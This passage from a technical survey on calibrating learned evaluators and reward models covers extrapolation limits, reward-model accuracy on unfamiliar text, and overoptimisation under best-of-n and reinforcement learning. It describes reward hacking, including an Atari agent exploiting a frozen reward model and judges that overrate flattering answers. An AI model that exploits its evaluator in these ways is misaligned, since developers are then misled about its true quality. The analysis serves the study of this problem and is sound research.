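|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.08 | ±0.10 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1.08 | ±0.01 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.08 | ±0.001 | 0 |

With more labels, the interval at 2 narrows around the wrong number, because each label helps locate the best line for the region between 0 and 1, and that line is wrong at 2.

With 100 labels, a test would usually detect the curvature, and a quadratic fit would be right on average at x = 2. But label noise strongly affects a flexible model's predictions outside the data. At x = 2, with the same 100 labels, the standard error is 0.05 for a line, 0.30 for a quadratic, 1.7 for a cubic and about 10 for a quartic, so each added degree multiplies the standard error by roughly six. *Into the danger zone* (2026) describes the same trade-off for polynomial approximations in low dimensions, where fast convergence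 outside the data comes "at the cost of exponential instability".

Knowing the curve perfectly between 0 and 1 would not determine its value at 2. Quality could follow x − 0.5x² throughout, or follow it up to x = 1 and then stay at 0.5. The two versions join smoothly and agree on every possible label between 0 and 1, but at x = 2 the first gives 0 and the second 0.5. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states the general result that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree within any chosen tolerance inside the window and differ arbitrarily outside it. The paper compares a sine wave with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. The polynomial stays within 0.01 of the wave between −π and π, but at 2π the wave is at 0 and the polynomial is near 12. When label noise is larger than the difference inside the window, no test on data from the window can tell the two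 apart.

More labels from the old region can therefore remove the second error only if we assume some link between that region and the cases outside it. *Into the danger zone* proves that, with such an assumption, enough samples from the old region make the error as small as desired in a somewhat larger region for the functions it considers, even if every test case lies outside the old one. It is hard to see why expert ratings of chatbot answers would meet such strict conditions.

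The choice of features is a more practical assumption. A network trained on raw x between −π and π has no data that show whether the wave repeats. If its inputs are sin x and cos x instead, points far outside the window land on the same circle as the training points, so the network no longer has to extrapolate. Both versions fit the training data equally well. Similarly, an evaluator of computer programs could use bugs per line instead of the number of bugs, which might put a 500-line program within the range of the labelled 50-line programs. This works only if quality depends on the rate of bugs, and labels on short programs may not show whether it does.

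### Bounds for the unlabelled scores

A team can also report the range of values that its assumptions allow instead of a single prediction. The earlier calibrator's last value is 0.75, at a score of 0.8. Suppose that 20% of the target policy's outputs score above 0.8, and that the other 80% have an average calibrated quality of 0.65. Those 80% contribute 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 to the policy value. The remaining 20% contribute 0.2 times their average quality, which nobody has measured.

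Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use this split for logged data in which the logging policy never takes some of the target policy's actions. They estimate the part with data in the usual way and bound the part without. If quality lies between 0 and 1, the unlabelled 20% contribute between 0 and 0.20, so the policy value lies between 0.52 and 0.72. Stronger assumptions narrow the range:

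| Assumption about outputs scoring above 0.8 | Their average quality | Policy value | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality lies between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.52 to 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Quality also cannot fall as the score rises | 0.75 to 1 | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.05 |
| Quality changes by at most 1 per unit of score | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Both of the last two | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.02 |

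The isotonic estimate is 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.67. If quality can't fall as the score rises, the true value is between 0.67 and 0.72. Otherwise, the estimate could be too high by as much as 0.15.

The limit on the rate of change, a Lipschitz condition, is the main subject of the paper by Khan and colleagues. The condition requires that the expected outcomes of two cases differ by at most L times the distance between them. In the table, L is 1 and the unlabelled scores are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.0. On average they are 0.1 above the last label, so their average quality is within 0.1 of 0.75.

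With several features, each labelled case sets a lower bound on the quality of every unlabelled case, equal to the fitted quality at the labelled case minus L times the distance between the two cases. The highest of these bounds applies. Unlabelled cases never tighten each other's bounds, so the calculation is quick even for a large dataset.

The data don't determine L. In this example quality rises by 0.5 per unit of score inside the range, but it could change faster outside it. Khan and colleagues suggest varying L to see how strong an assumption a conclusion needs. If the team wants to show that the new policy is worth more than 0.60, even L = 2 is enough, because the lower bound is then 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.63.

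Distance is harder to define for text than for scores. Khan and colleagues say that the choice of distance measure should come from domain knowledge about which features the outcome varies smoothly with. Most measures of textual similarity would place two medical answers that differ only in a decimal point close together, even though one of them could be dangerous.

All these ranges leave out sampling error and assume that the average of 0.65 for the familiar scores is right for the target policy.

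### Does quality keep rising with the score?

Landesberg and Narayan treat monotonicity, the assumption that quality does not fall as the score rises, as a modelling choice that makes the fit more stable. They check it by comparing a monotone fit's prediction errors on held-out labels with those of the index-based fit described earlier, which does not require monotonicity.

A simpler check is to compare average labels in neighbouring groups of scores. It has to use raw averages, because isotonic regression hides any decline by pooling.

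This check needs more labels than many teams have. With 50 labels in each group and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the labels, the standard error of the difference is 0.04, so a drop of 0.05 could easily be chance. Detecting a drop of that size four times out of five takes about 250 labels per group.

Passing the check inside the labeled range is also weak evidence about quality above it. In the example of detailed answers, quality rises until x = 1 and falls immediately after, so the labels would support monotonicity no matter how many there were. At x = 2, monotonicity would imply a quality of at least 0.5, but the actual quality is 0.

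The assumption is especially doubtful at the top of the scale. Landesberg and Narayan note that cheap judges can give flattery high scores, and when they do, unusually many of the highest-scoring answers will be flattering.

Labeling some outputs from above the range tests the assumption directly. Suppose experts rate a random 25 of them and the average is 0.62. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.04, so 0.62 is more than three standard errors below 0.75 and the assumption is very probably false. These labels also make the assumption unnecessary. The 95% interval they contribute to the policy value is ±0.016, or about 0.03 wide, compared with 0.05 under monotonicity. If the labels are pass or fail, the interval is at most about 0.08 wide, still much narrower than 0.20.

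### Familiar scores, unfamiliar cases

The standard-error formula also shows that an output can be very unfamiliar even when its score is ordinary. Suppose a judge adds up accuracy and polish, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. Among the labelled answers the two have a correlation of 0.95, because careful writers tend to be accurate as well. A new policy then writes an answer with a polish of +1.5 and an accuracy of −1.5. Its total score is 0, which is average, and each feature is within its normal range, but the combination is new.

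With two features, the formula for the standard error becomes σ√[(1 + D²)/n], where D is the distance from the centre after allowing for the correlation. With 100 labels, three answers compare as follows:

| Polish | Accuracy | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10σ |
| +1.5 | +1.5 | 3 | 0.18σ |
| +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.95σ |

The prediction for the polished but inaccurate answer is more uncertain than the one for a case five units out in the earlier example. A calibration function that uses only the score gives this answer the same output as the average answer. Xu and colleagues connect such missing combinations with spurious correlations. For example, if camels appear only in deserts in the training photographs, the data don't cover every direction, and the network may extrapolate wrongly.

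Landesberg and Narayan's test on Python programs shows how little a calibrated estimate can respond to a change of policy. GPT-4o-mini predicted whether each program would pass its unit tests, and they calibrated its predictions on programs by GPT-4o, 87.4% of which passed. Only 80.9% of GPT-4o-mini's own programs passed, but the mean residual (true pass rate minus calibrated estimate) was −0.065, so the estimate was still 87.4%. For a policy instructed to write buggy code, the true pass rate was 56.0% and the mean residual was −0.28, which gives an estimate of 84%.

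Landesberg and Narayan point to sparse labels at low scores to explain the error for the buggy policy. About 31% of its programs scored below the tenth percentile of the calibration policy's scores. For these programs to account for the whole error of 0.28, the fit would have had to overstate their pass rate by 0.28/0.31 = 0.90, predicting that nearly all of them pass when nearly all fail. Some of the error therefore probably came from programs that scored above the tenth percentile.

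The paper attributes the smaller failure to a model judging its own work. A judge that can barely tell correct programs from wrong ones would produce the same result, and this judge's pass-or-fail verdicts on code were close to useless. When scores carry little information, the fitted function is nearly flat and predicts roughly the calibration set's average for any policy.

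## How much accuracy do reward models lose on unfamiliar prompts and responses?

To test a reward model on unfamiliar text, researchers take pairs of responses for which a person or a strong model has already picked the better one, and count how often the reward model scores that response higher. Guessing yields 50%. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) quotes two losses. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when some words in the responses were replaced with random ones, and it fell by up to 7 points for implicit reward models, which developers derive from a preference-tuned language model. In both cases, the paper behind the figure measured something different.

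### Unfamiliar responses

The first figure comes from LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, and the cause of the fall was translation, not random words. They tested one small open reward model on pairs of English text summaries, then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The averages over the three languages were:

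| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

(Calibration error here compares the model's confidence in its choices with how often they are right. The researchers sort the pairs into ten groups by confidence and average the gaps.)

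Translating the responses lowered the model's accuracy by 6.6 points, about 30% of its original 22.3-point advantage over guessing. Some of that loss may come from poor translation, which can blur the difference between two summaries.

In a separate test with random words, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at varying rates. Accuracy fell as the rate rose, and the translation results were similar to those at a rate of about 15%. They warn that it is unclear whether the original preference still holds at high rates.

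A more common kind of unfamiliarity is another model's way of writing. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a reward model on answers from GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and others, then tried it on answers from the model they wanted to improve. It agreed with human raters on 56% of pairs. They also trained a version on data in which the longer answer was the better one only half the time. Its accuracy, averaged over ten kinds of task, was:

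| Who wrote the test answers | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| The models in the training data | 80% | 67% |
| The target model | 66% | 46% |

The reward model had clearly learned to use more than length when judging familiar answers. But it did slightly worse than guessing on the target model's answers when the shorter answer was better. One explanation is that length is visible in any text, so it still affects the score when subtler cues no longer work.

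### Unfamiliar prompts

LeVine and colleagues' reward model lost only 2 points of accuracy when they translated the prompts, and even completely random prompts lowered its accuracy less than they expected. A reward model that hardly uses the prompt loses little accuracy when the prompt changes, but it also can't penalise a well-written summary of the wrong text.

Rewording a prompt is a milder change, and sometimes it barely lowers accuracy. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a reward model that scores a robot's progress from camera images and a written goal. New wordings of the goal lowered its pairwise accuracy by 0.002. The developers had trained it on several wordings of each goal and used a pretrained language model to encode them, so the new wordings were similar to its training data. It was harder for the model to score attempts at closing a drawer after training only on opening one.

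Chatbot reward models look less stable in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how they handle diverse preferences. Across paraphrased prompts, several models averaged only 50% to 60% on ranking consistency, and some were below 20%. Low consistency is compatible with a small loss of accuracy. A model that gets 30% of pairs wrong before the rewording and a different 30% wrong afterwards is 70% accurate both times, but it has reversed its choice on 60% of the pairs.

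### Other datasets and domains

A reward model usually scores lower on someone else's test set than on its own. That comparison mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty, since the other test set may simply be harder. It is fairer to keep the test set fixed and change the training set, which the results of Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, make possible. They used UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 chose between answers to a wide range of prompts; Chatbot Arena, where people chose between chatbots; and HH-RLHF, where people chose between replies in conversations with Claude. For an ordinary reward model built on Gemma 2B, the accuracies were:

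| Training data | UltraFeedback test | Arena test | HH-RLHF test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| Arena | 66.2% | 74.1% | 54.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.4% |

On the Arena test, training on UltraFeedback worked as well as training on Arena itself, perhaps because UltraFeedback is about 15 times larger. On the HH-RLHF test, training on UltraFeedback lowered accuracy by 12 points. Some of that loss probably comes from the change of raters, from GPT-4 to people, rather than from extrapolation.

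Reward models seem to transfer better to subjects close to the one they were trained on. Liu and colleagues' survey cites work by Zeng and colleagues in which a reward model for maths solutions also did well in physics and chemistry, but did worse in psychology and history. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a judge that looks up outside evidence before scoring long answers. The judge learned from only 27,000 examples but still beat strong competitors on test sets unlike its training data. This makes it the better choice for such cases, but the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the judge itself lost.

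A very small part of the training data can determine how a reward model treats a whole class of prompts. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) labelled 186,000 chatbot replies by using a language model to classify what users wrote next. Users often complained when the chatbot rightly refused a request, so the researchers added a step that corrected the labels on 572 of these refusals, or 0.3% of the data. Without this step, the smaller reward model's accuracy in preferring a proper refusal fell from 90% to 29%, while its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer, rose from 72% to 97%.

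### Implicit and explicit reward models

An explicit reward model has an added output layer that returns the reward. Training a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also defines a reward:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the trained policy, π_ref is the model before this training and β is a constant. A response has a high implicit reward if the training made it more probable.

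The survey's 7-point gap is the largest Lin and colleagues found between explicit and implicit reward models on unfamiliar data. The average gap over their five settings, which included new prompts, new responses and whole new datasets, was 3 points. Both types lost far more accuracy than that when they moved from familiar to unfamiliar data. Averaged over nine combinations of base model and training set, each type scored about 77% on its own test set, but on other datasets the explicit models scored 66% and the implicit ones 63%.

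It is odd that there is a gap at all, because the two types can share the same base model, data and loss function. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace it to how each type generalises from one wording to another. Take a prompt to which "Yes" is the better answer and "No" the worse, and suppose that training changes only the last layer. One training step on an explicit model changes the reward of any other answer in proportion to

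h(answer) · [h(Yes) − h(No)],

where h is the network's internal representation, a list of numbers that tends to reflect meaning. If h(Yes) = (1, 0) and h(No) = (−1, 0), the bracket is (2, 0). An unseen "Sure" at (0.9, 0.2) then gains 1.8 units of reward, while an unseen "Never" at (−0.8, 0.3) loses 1.6. The model now ranks two words correctly that it has never had a label for.

In an implicit model, the same step acts on the words themselves. Suppose the four words start out equally probable, and the step adds 1 to the unnormalised log-probability of "Yes" and subtracts 1 from that of "No". After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, the log-probabilities change by +0.76 for "Yes", −1.24 for "No" and −0.24 for both "Sure" and "Never". Because "Sure" and "Never" change by the same amount, the model still can't rank one above the other. Razin and colleagues prove that with one-word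 answers and a frozen representation, accuracy on unseen words stays at 50% however long training lasts. With longer answers, raising the reward of one response can even lower the reward of its paraphrase.

In a controlled test, researchers wrote a few responses that agree with a statement and a few that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were about 2% accurate, ranking nearly every pair backwards.

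An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. This is evidence against a rival explanation, that the model has to learn both and producing answers is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never produced a valid route.

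They then trained both types on real data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | More of the same | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | More of the same | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
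| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row strongly supports the proposed mechanism, because the subject is the same and only the form of the solutions differs. In the last row, neither type does better than guessing, so nearly perfect accuracy in one domain did not carry over outside it.

The implicit models' 10-point lead in the third row has no accepted explanation and may not be general. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit version scored 83% on a benchmark's reasoning questions and the implicit version scored 72%. The two papers' results also differ on familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found no gap on average. There is good evidence that implicit models depend on wording, but it is still unclear which type to prefer in a new domain.

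### From easy problems to hard ones

Evaluators are less accurate on harder problems even when they haven't been fitted to easy ones. For their survey, Liu and colleagues prompted general language models to judge whether solutions were correct. OpenAI's o3 judged 96.5% of solutions correctly on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 84.5% on the harder OlympiadBench. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 54.7%. Accuracy dropped for every model tested, though these models date from 2025 or earlier and current ones probably score higher.

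The survey also reports that reward models that score each step of a solution do well on problems like those in their training data, but worse on harder ones at the level of the AIME, a difficult American school competition. Reward models trained on easy problems can still help with harder ones. Sun and colleagues, whose results the survey reports, used one to weight the votes among many sampled answers to harder problems, and did 8% to 10% better than with a plain majority vote.

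Weighted voting works because even a slightly higher average reward for right solutions can change the result. Suppose that 40 of 100 sampled solutions reach the right answer, 45 reach the same wrong answer and the other 15 are scattered across different wrong answers. A plain vote picks the wrong answer. If the reward averages 0.6 for the right solutions and 0.5 for the wrong ones, the weighted totals are 24 and 22.5, so the right answer wins.

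Accuracy also depends on whether the reward model writes out its reasoning. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that the survey cites, grade-school maths was familiar and competition maths was unfamiliar. Two reward models with the same base model each chose the best of 32 answers to the competition problems. The one that wrote out its reasoning chose correctly 44.6% of the time, compared with about 39% for the one that only returned a number. Writing out the reasoning makes scoring slower.

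Some pairs are hard because the wrong answer looks better. RM-Bench, a benchmark with three levels of difficulty, tests at its hard level whether a reward model can ignore misleading cues such as length and style. Peng and colleagues compared ten reward models on it and on RewardBench, an older benchmark. Four of them show the range:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
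|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 94.3% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4% | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| WildReward 8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |

The Skywork model ranks second of the ten models on RewardBench but scores below chance on the hard pairs. WildReward ranks lower on RewardBench but does better on the hard pairs. Its developers suggest this is because it learned from real users, who complain about answers that are long and wrong.

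### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness?

Reward models are often used to pick the best of n sampled answers. Pairwise accuracy can be a poor guide to how well they do this, because it counts every pair equally, while the choice depends only on which answer ranks first. Suppose a question has 16 right and 16 wrong answers, which make 256 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A reward model that ranks one wrong answer first and orders everything else perfectly has an accuracy of 94% but picks a wrong answer. A model that ranks a right answer first and orders the rest at random picks correctly, though its accuracy is about 53%.

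The measured relationship between benchmark accuracy and best-of-n results is weak too. Liu and colleagues' survey cites rank correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 for RewardBench, and between 0 and 0.7 for a newer benchmark, RMB. Across the ten reward models in Peng and colleagues' comparison, success at selecting factually correct answers from several candidates has a rank correlation of −0.15 with RewardBench and 0.55 with the hard level of RM-Bench. Ten models are too few to make either figure precise, but the hard pairs would have been a better guide for a team choosing a reward model to select answers. Accuracy is also a poor predictor of how good a policy becomes when developers train it against the reward model.

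Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* that fixed test sets cover too little of what users ask. Their method searches a large pool of unlabelled prompts for cases where two reward models disagree strongly, then has an oracle decide which model is right. This finds differences between models with few labels, but it is less suited to finding errors that all the models share, because those cause no disagreement.

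### Good calibration on half of a test set

A reward model's accuracy can fall while its calibration improves. In LeVine and colleagues' test, translating the prompts lowered accuracy but also reduced calibration error from 14.5% to 10.8%. In their random-word test, calibration was worst when they altered only some of the words in the responses, because accuracy dropped faster than confidence. A reward model can therefore be most overconfident on responses that still look almost normal. When they scrambled the responses heavily, confidence dropped as well, and calibration was better than on the original text.

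Peng and colleagues report a calibration error of only 2.76% for WildReward, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. They took the pairs at RM-Bench's normal level and turned the difference between the two scores into a confidence,

confidence = σ(a × difference + b),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. They fitted a and b on half the pairs and measured the error on the other half. The differences do carry information, since keeping only the pairs with a difference above 0.2, about half of them, raised accuracy to 87%.

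But both halves contain the same mix of prompts and kinds of response, so the check covers only sampling error in the fit. On hard pairs, the 8B model's accuracy is 69.7% instead of 78.4%. If its average confidence stayed near 78%, its calibration error there would be at least 8.7 points, three times the reported figure. The same calculation gives at least 30 points for the Skywork model. Score differences might be smaller on hard pairs, which would lower the confidence, but data from normal pairs can't show whether this happens.

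Errors can also cancel within the test set, as they did for the judge that overrated flattering answers and underrated terse ones. A reward model that is 80% confident on every pair, but right on 95% of chat pairs and 65% of code pairs, would have a calibration error close to zero on a benchmark with equal numbers of chat and code pairs.

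## What changes when a policy is optimised against the evaluator?

Optimisation picks outputs for their scores, whereas the test answers in the previous section were chosen without regard to score. An output can score highly either because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it.

Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If a developer samples 64 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages 3.3, of which half is quality and half is error. The evaluator is therefore unbiased across all outputs but overrates the selected ones by 1.66 on average. A calibration function fitted to plenty of labels would correct this by predicting a quality of 1.66 for a score of 3.3, but labels for scores that high are hard to get.

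### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt from a base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. For an answer to win, the other n − 1 must score lower. If a fraction u of the base policy's answers score lower than a given answer, selection makes that answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as common. With n = 64, the highest-scoring answers become 64 times as common, while answers at the 90th percentile become about a twelfth as common. The selected answer usually scores in roughly the top 1/64 of the base policy's answers. A random sample of 200 labelled answers contains about three from that range.

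The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output of the new policy, take the log of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy, then average. Here the log is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u over the chosen answers is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 64 this is 3.17 nats (units of natural log). With 200 labelled answers to the same kind of prompt, the supply of relevant labels runs out quickly:

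| n | Divergence (nats) | Labels in the top 1/n of scores | Chosen answers that outscore every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.5 | 7% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.1 | 24% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.2 | 84% |

The last column gives the probability that the best of n answers scores higher than all 200 calibration answers. This is n/(n + 200), because the highest of n + 200 scores is equally likely to be any of them. At n = 64, an isotonic fit therefore repeats its last value for about a quarter of the selected answers. Importance weighting can't supply labels above the highest calibration score, and it would reduce the effective sample size of the calibration set from 200 to about 6.

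A rare flaw in the evaluator can do a lot of damage under best-of-n selection. Suppose an evaluator scores 99.9% of answers perfectly, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, but gives the top score to the other 0.1%, which are worthless. Best-of-n first raises true quality, from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.94 at n = 31. As n grows further, the candidates include a worthless answer more often, and overoptimisation occurs: true quality falls to 0.77 at n = 256 and 0.36 at n = 1,024, while the average score keeps rising towards 1. A calibration set of 200 random answers would contain none of these worthless answers 82% of the time.

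For a single prompt, best-of-n changes how often each score occurs but not the mix of answers at each score, so it causes covariate shift without mapping shift. This no longer holds when many prompts are pooled, because selection also changes the share of high-scored answers that come from each prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the base policy's answers score above 0.9 on 20% of tries for easy prompts and 1% for hard ones. About 95% of the high-scored answers in a random calibration set are then to easy prompts. With 64 tries, nearly every easy prompt gets an answer above 0.9, but so do 47% of the hard ones, which raises the hard prompts' share of high-scored answers to 32%. If high-scored answers are correct 95% of the time on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones, as in the earlier example, the calibration set predicts that 93% of the selected high-scored answers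 are correct, when only 84% are.

Reinforcement learning can move further from the base policy than best-of-n can, because it changes the policy itself. Answers that the base policy would not produce in a million samples can become common after training.

### The overoptimisation curves

Leike and colleagues illustrated the problem in their 2018 proposal with an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward predicted by the model kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. Because the model was frozen, no new feedback could close the loopholes the agent found.

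Tracing this effect in language models takes more human labels than most teams can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used up to 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gain in gold score:

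best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β sets how fast the gain per unit shrinks. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach. The gain is back to zero at d = 5. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the base policy.

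Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt (about 6 nats). The curve still fit when they checked it with 60,000 (about 10 nats), which is an unusually strict test.

They relate the two terms to two kinds of error. With independent, normally distributed errors like those in the opening example, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

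Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

This share is always positive, so random error slows the gain in quality but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues link this slowing to α, which is smaller than the corresponding slope for the proxy score. They attribute the decline in quality, and most of β, to answers leaving the region where the proxy has training data. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't separate it from other possible causes.

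Larger proxies had a smaller β. More labels also helped, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same labels four times didn't change it. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Many developers subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to prevent overoptimisation. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping, because training ended at a smaller divergence but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a safe limit in nats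 for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

The gold model is also a learned evaluator, and the proxies share its GPT-3 architecture. If both make the same mistake, this design counts it as quality, so the curves could understate the damage as humans would judge it. They also leave out cases where human raters prefer an answer that only looks right.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic function of the divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

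### How much optimisation can the labels support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, starting from a simplified model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt. The data consist of M comparisons, and the policy can move at most K nats from a base policy that knows nothing about quality. They prove that

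gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term limits how strongly the policy can favour its best responses. The other term comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of those 2pM, and the maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the log of their number.

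With p = 0.01, 1,000 comparisons support about 3 nats of optimisation and a gain of at most 2.5σ, while 100,000 comparisons support 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.9σ. So a hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by less than 60%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the data for that proxy can't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. Tests on the larger proxies favour the square root.

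Each increase in M came from adding new prompts, with the number of comparisons fixed at 300 per prompt. The slow growth therefore applies to labelling more prompts, and growth could differ if more labels were added to the same prompts.

The theory suggests letting the policy move about ln(pM) nats, but p has no obvious value for real prompts. The model also assumes that a label on one response gives no information about any other, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. And the researchers used the gold scores to locate each peak, which a team with only the proxy can't do.

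### Retraining the reward model on the old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat overoptimisation as covariate shift. They call the policy that produced the labelled answers π¹ and the current policy πⁱ. As in the result by Munos and colleagues, if a reward model can't match human preferences everywhere, its best fit depends on which policy's answers it is fitted to, even with unlimited labels. Training on the labels finds the best fit on π¹'s answers, but optimising πⁱ requires the best fit on πⁱ's answers.

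In the earlier example of detailed answers, the best straight-line fit for x between 0 and 1 rises by 0.5 per unit of detail, while the best fit for x between 1 and 2 falls by 0.5. A policy trained against the first line will keep adding detail after x = 1, when it should be cutting detail. Collecting more labels below x = 1 won't prevent this.

Their remedy is to apply importance weights to the old labels. A labelled pair consists of a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b to a prompt s. Its weight is

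w = [πⁱ(a | s) πⁱ(b | s)] / [π¹(a | s) π¹(b | s)].

The probabilities of the prompt and of the annotator's choice cancel in the weight, because neither depends on the policy. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write answer a and half as likely to write answer b, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. Developers can compute the weights from the two policies' output probabilities, without collecting new answers or labels.

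Ackermann and colleagues train the policy on 100,000 samples, retrain the reward model on the weighted pairs, and then resume training the policy. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be ideal but would take too long. Each time they switch to the retrained reward model, they also reset the value model and change the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy instead of from π¹.

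They first tried the method on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model too small to fit the true reward. Ordinary training stalled, while three rounds of the corrected version came close to the best possible policy. They then trained language models on about 278,000 pairs, labelled by a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of outputs that the gold model preferred to a reference answer:

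| Task and base model | Ordinary RL | Corrected, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and about 3 points for chat. Only the first row averages more than one run; its three runs had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano provided both the training labels and the final judgements, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a timed run, the extra training added 19% to the total time.

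### When the weights fail

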